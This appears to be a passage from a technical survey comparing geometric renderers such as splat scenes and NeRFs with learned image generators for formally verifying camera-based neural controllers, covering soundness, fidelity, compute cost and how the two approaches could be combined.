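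The same omission is explicit in a deterministic model. For each position and heading of the taxiing aircraft, it would have to either show a dash or not, or produce a grey blend that the real camera never sees. Its bounds are therefore narrow partly because it leaves out images the camera could capture. This is acceptable for a controller that plays a game, but much less so for one that drives on a road.

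The stochastic model errs in the safer direction. Its verifier lets the sun's height change freely from one image to the next, so the proof also covers a sun that jumps from the horizon to overhead in a twentieth of a second. No such day exists. Covering it makes the proof harder without making it less sound. (Akinwande and colleagues don't claim soundness against rounding errors inside the software that computes their bounds. The same caveat applies to the renderer tools that use CROWN on graphics cards.)

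Katz and colleagues and Geng and colleagues, who use learned generators, checked fidelity more carefully than Li and colleagues, who use abstract rendering. Katz and colleagues tested whether their set of images comes close to the simulator's images, and Geng and colleagues compared the controller's commands on generated and simulator images. Li and colleagues checked their abstract images only against sampled renderings. Researchers could also apply the recall metric to a renderer by taking photographs at known poses and measuring how far each one lies from the abstract image for its cell.

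### Cost

Learned generators are much faster per image. At 96 by 96 pixels, Geng and colleagues' model takes 0.7 seconds for twenty steps, or 0.035 seconds for each image and the command that follows. AbstractSplat took 256 seconds to bound one image of that size, about 7,000 times as long. One reason is that scene models are larger. A pine-tree scene of 113,368 blobs, with 13 numbers for each blob's position, shape, opacity and colour, contains about 1.5 million numbers, around 50 times as many as the stochastic world model. Another reason is that the blobs interact in pairs.

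The pendulum and pole-balancing games offer the closest thing to an equal comparison. Estornell and colleagues verified them with moving cut-outs, and Geng and colleagues with a generator. At about the same resolution, the generator took less than 0.04 seconds per step for either game, while the cut-outs took 4 and 17 seconds. But the cut-out images were in colour, the controllers had different architectures, and the machines probably differed.

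Part of the advantage comes from the choice of problem, since the image depends on at most two state variables in all of these generator proofs. If a splat scene were used for the braking car, the images would depend only on distance, so one could bound them once and reuse the bounds for every speed. Cutting 60 m into 1 cm slices gives 6,000 images. At 125 seconds each, the time AbstractSplat took for such a range in the pine scene at 49 by 49 pixels, they would take about 208 hours. The complete proof by Akinwande and colleagues took 1,043 GPU-hours. Rendering would therefore be feasible here, provided the car drifted sideways by no more than a centimetre. Allowing 10 cm of drift would multiply the 208 hours by ten, and an uncertain heading would multiply them again.

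Learned generators are also subject to this growth. Cai and colleagues warn in the longer version of their paper that the time could grow exponentially once the state has more than two variables. Geng and colleagues' best method left 55.55% of the braking car's four-variable starting set undecided after 800 seconds, even though their model was fast enough to allow over 13,000 verifier calls in that time.

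Unrolling is also expensive. For the taxiing aircraft, going from one step to two increased the total time from 51 hours to 3,955. Each unrolled step adds another copy of the generator and the controller, and two more latents. In the braking test, the three-step analysis took 374 GPU-hours with a convolutional network and 3,609 with a larger generator and controller that use attention. (Both figures are for a controller running at 10 Hz, and Cai and colleagues added up times from machines of different speeds.)

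The network that reads the image can take more compute to verify than the model that produces it, and a faster camera model would not remove that part of the computation. Akinwande and colleagues spent 10 GPU-hours on each of three distance estimators, using the same world model. They proved 120 cells safe with a convolutional network of 98,000 parameters, 55 with an attention network of similar size, and only 10 with one of 1.73 million parameters. The largest network was also the most accurate, with an average error of 17 cm instead of 38 cm.

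### Is explicit geometry too simple for the real world?

Others doubted geometric camera models outside structured settings before Geng and colleagues did. Katz and colleagues write that complicated real-world settings often have no exact geometric mapping from the state to the controller's input. Cai and colleagues say that geometric camera models don't apply to complex scenarios, and cite Habeeb and colleagues' exact-cell method as their example.

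The objection was fair for that method, but fitted scenes largely remove the problem for shapes. Li and colleagues computed bounds for splat scenes of a real garden with 524,407 blobs and a real tree stump with 751,333, without anyone entering shapes by hand. The generators were tested on simpler scenes. The taxiing GAN draws a runway in 128 grey pixels, while the original simulator images contain 216,000 colour values. Geng and colleagues note that their model may struggle with cluttered backgrounds, among other things.

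The objection still holds for changes in light, weather and traffic, which a generator can learn if someone collects examples. It can also learn the imperfections of a particular camera, such as blur and lens distortion.

So far, that advantage is mostly unrealized, because all of the generators described here learned from simulators and so imitate existing renderers. They are useful because they compress a complicated renderer into a network small enough to verify, but this adds a second approximation on top of the simulator's own mismatch with reality. There is some evidence that learned models can find real faults. Akinwande and colleagues cite a study in which failures found in a learned world model also occurred on a real system.

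### What is fixed and what is learned

Renderers and learned generators are best distinguished by how much of the computation from state to image is a fixed formula. Whether a model is learned does not separate them, because splat scenes are also fitted to photographs, and CROWN bounds a NeRF's network with the same rules it uses for a generator.

In a triangle mesh, everything except the scene's measurements and colours is fixed. In a splat scene, training determines the blobs, while the projection and blending rule are fixed. In a NeRF, training determines what is at each point, while the camera rays and the sum along them are fixed. The stochastic world model fixes much less. Its latent can change the appearance only through a few simple operations, but training determines how the picture depends on distance. In a GAN or a deterministic world model, training determines almost everything.

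Each fixed formula in a renderer rules out a class of mistakes. For example, if a flat sign facing the camera is 20 pixels wide at 10 m, it must be 40 pixels wide at 5 m. A renderer can't get this wrong, whatever it learned, but a learned generator could make the sign 35 pixels wide, which matters when a controller judges distance by size. The formulas don't guarantee that the sign is in the right place, or that it exists. A NeRF also has some freedom that real surfaces lack. In Li and colleagues' version, the density at a point is the same from every direction, but the colour can depend on the direction in any way the network has learned, so a wall may change colour between two photographs.

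The two approaches could also work together. An engineer could train a small generator on pictures from a splat scene, then use abstract rendering once to bound how much the controller's commands on the generator's images differ from its commands on the scene's images in each cell of poses. The engineer could then run the closed-loop proof on the generator, with the commands widened by that bound. The result would hold for the splat scene, whose geometry people can inspect, and the slow abstract rendering would not have to be repeated at every control step. It would still have to cover every pose the vehicle might reach, and the bound would have to be small enough for the proof to succeed.
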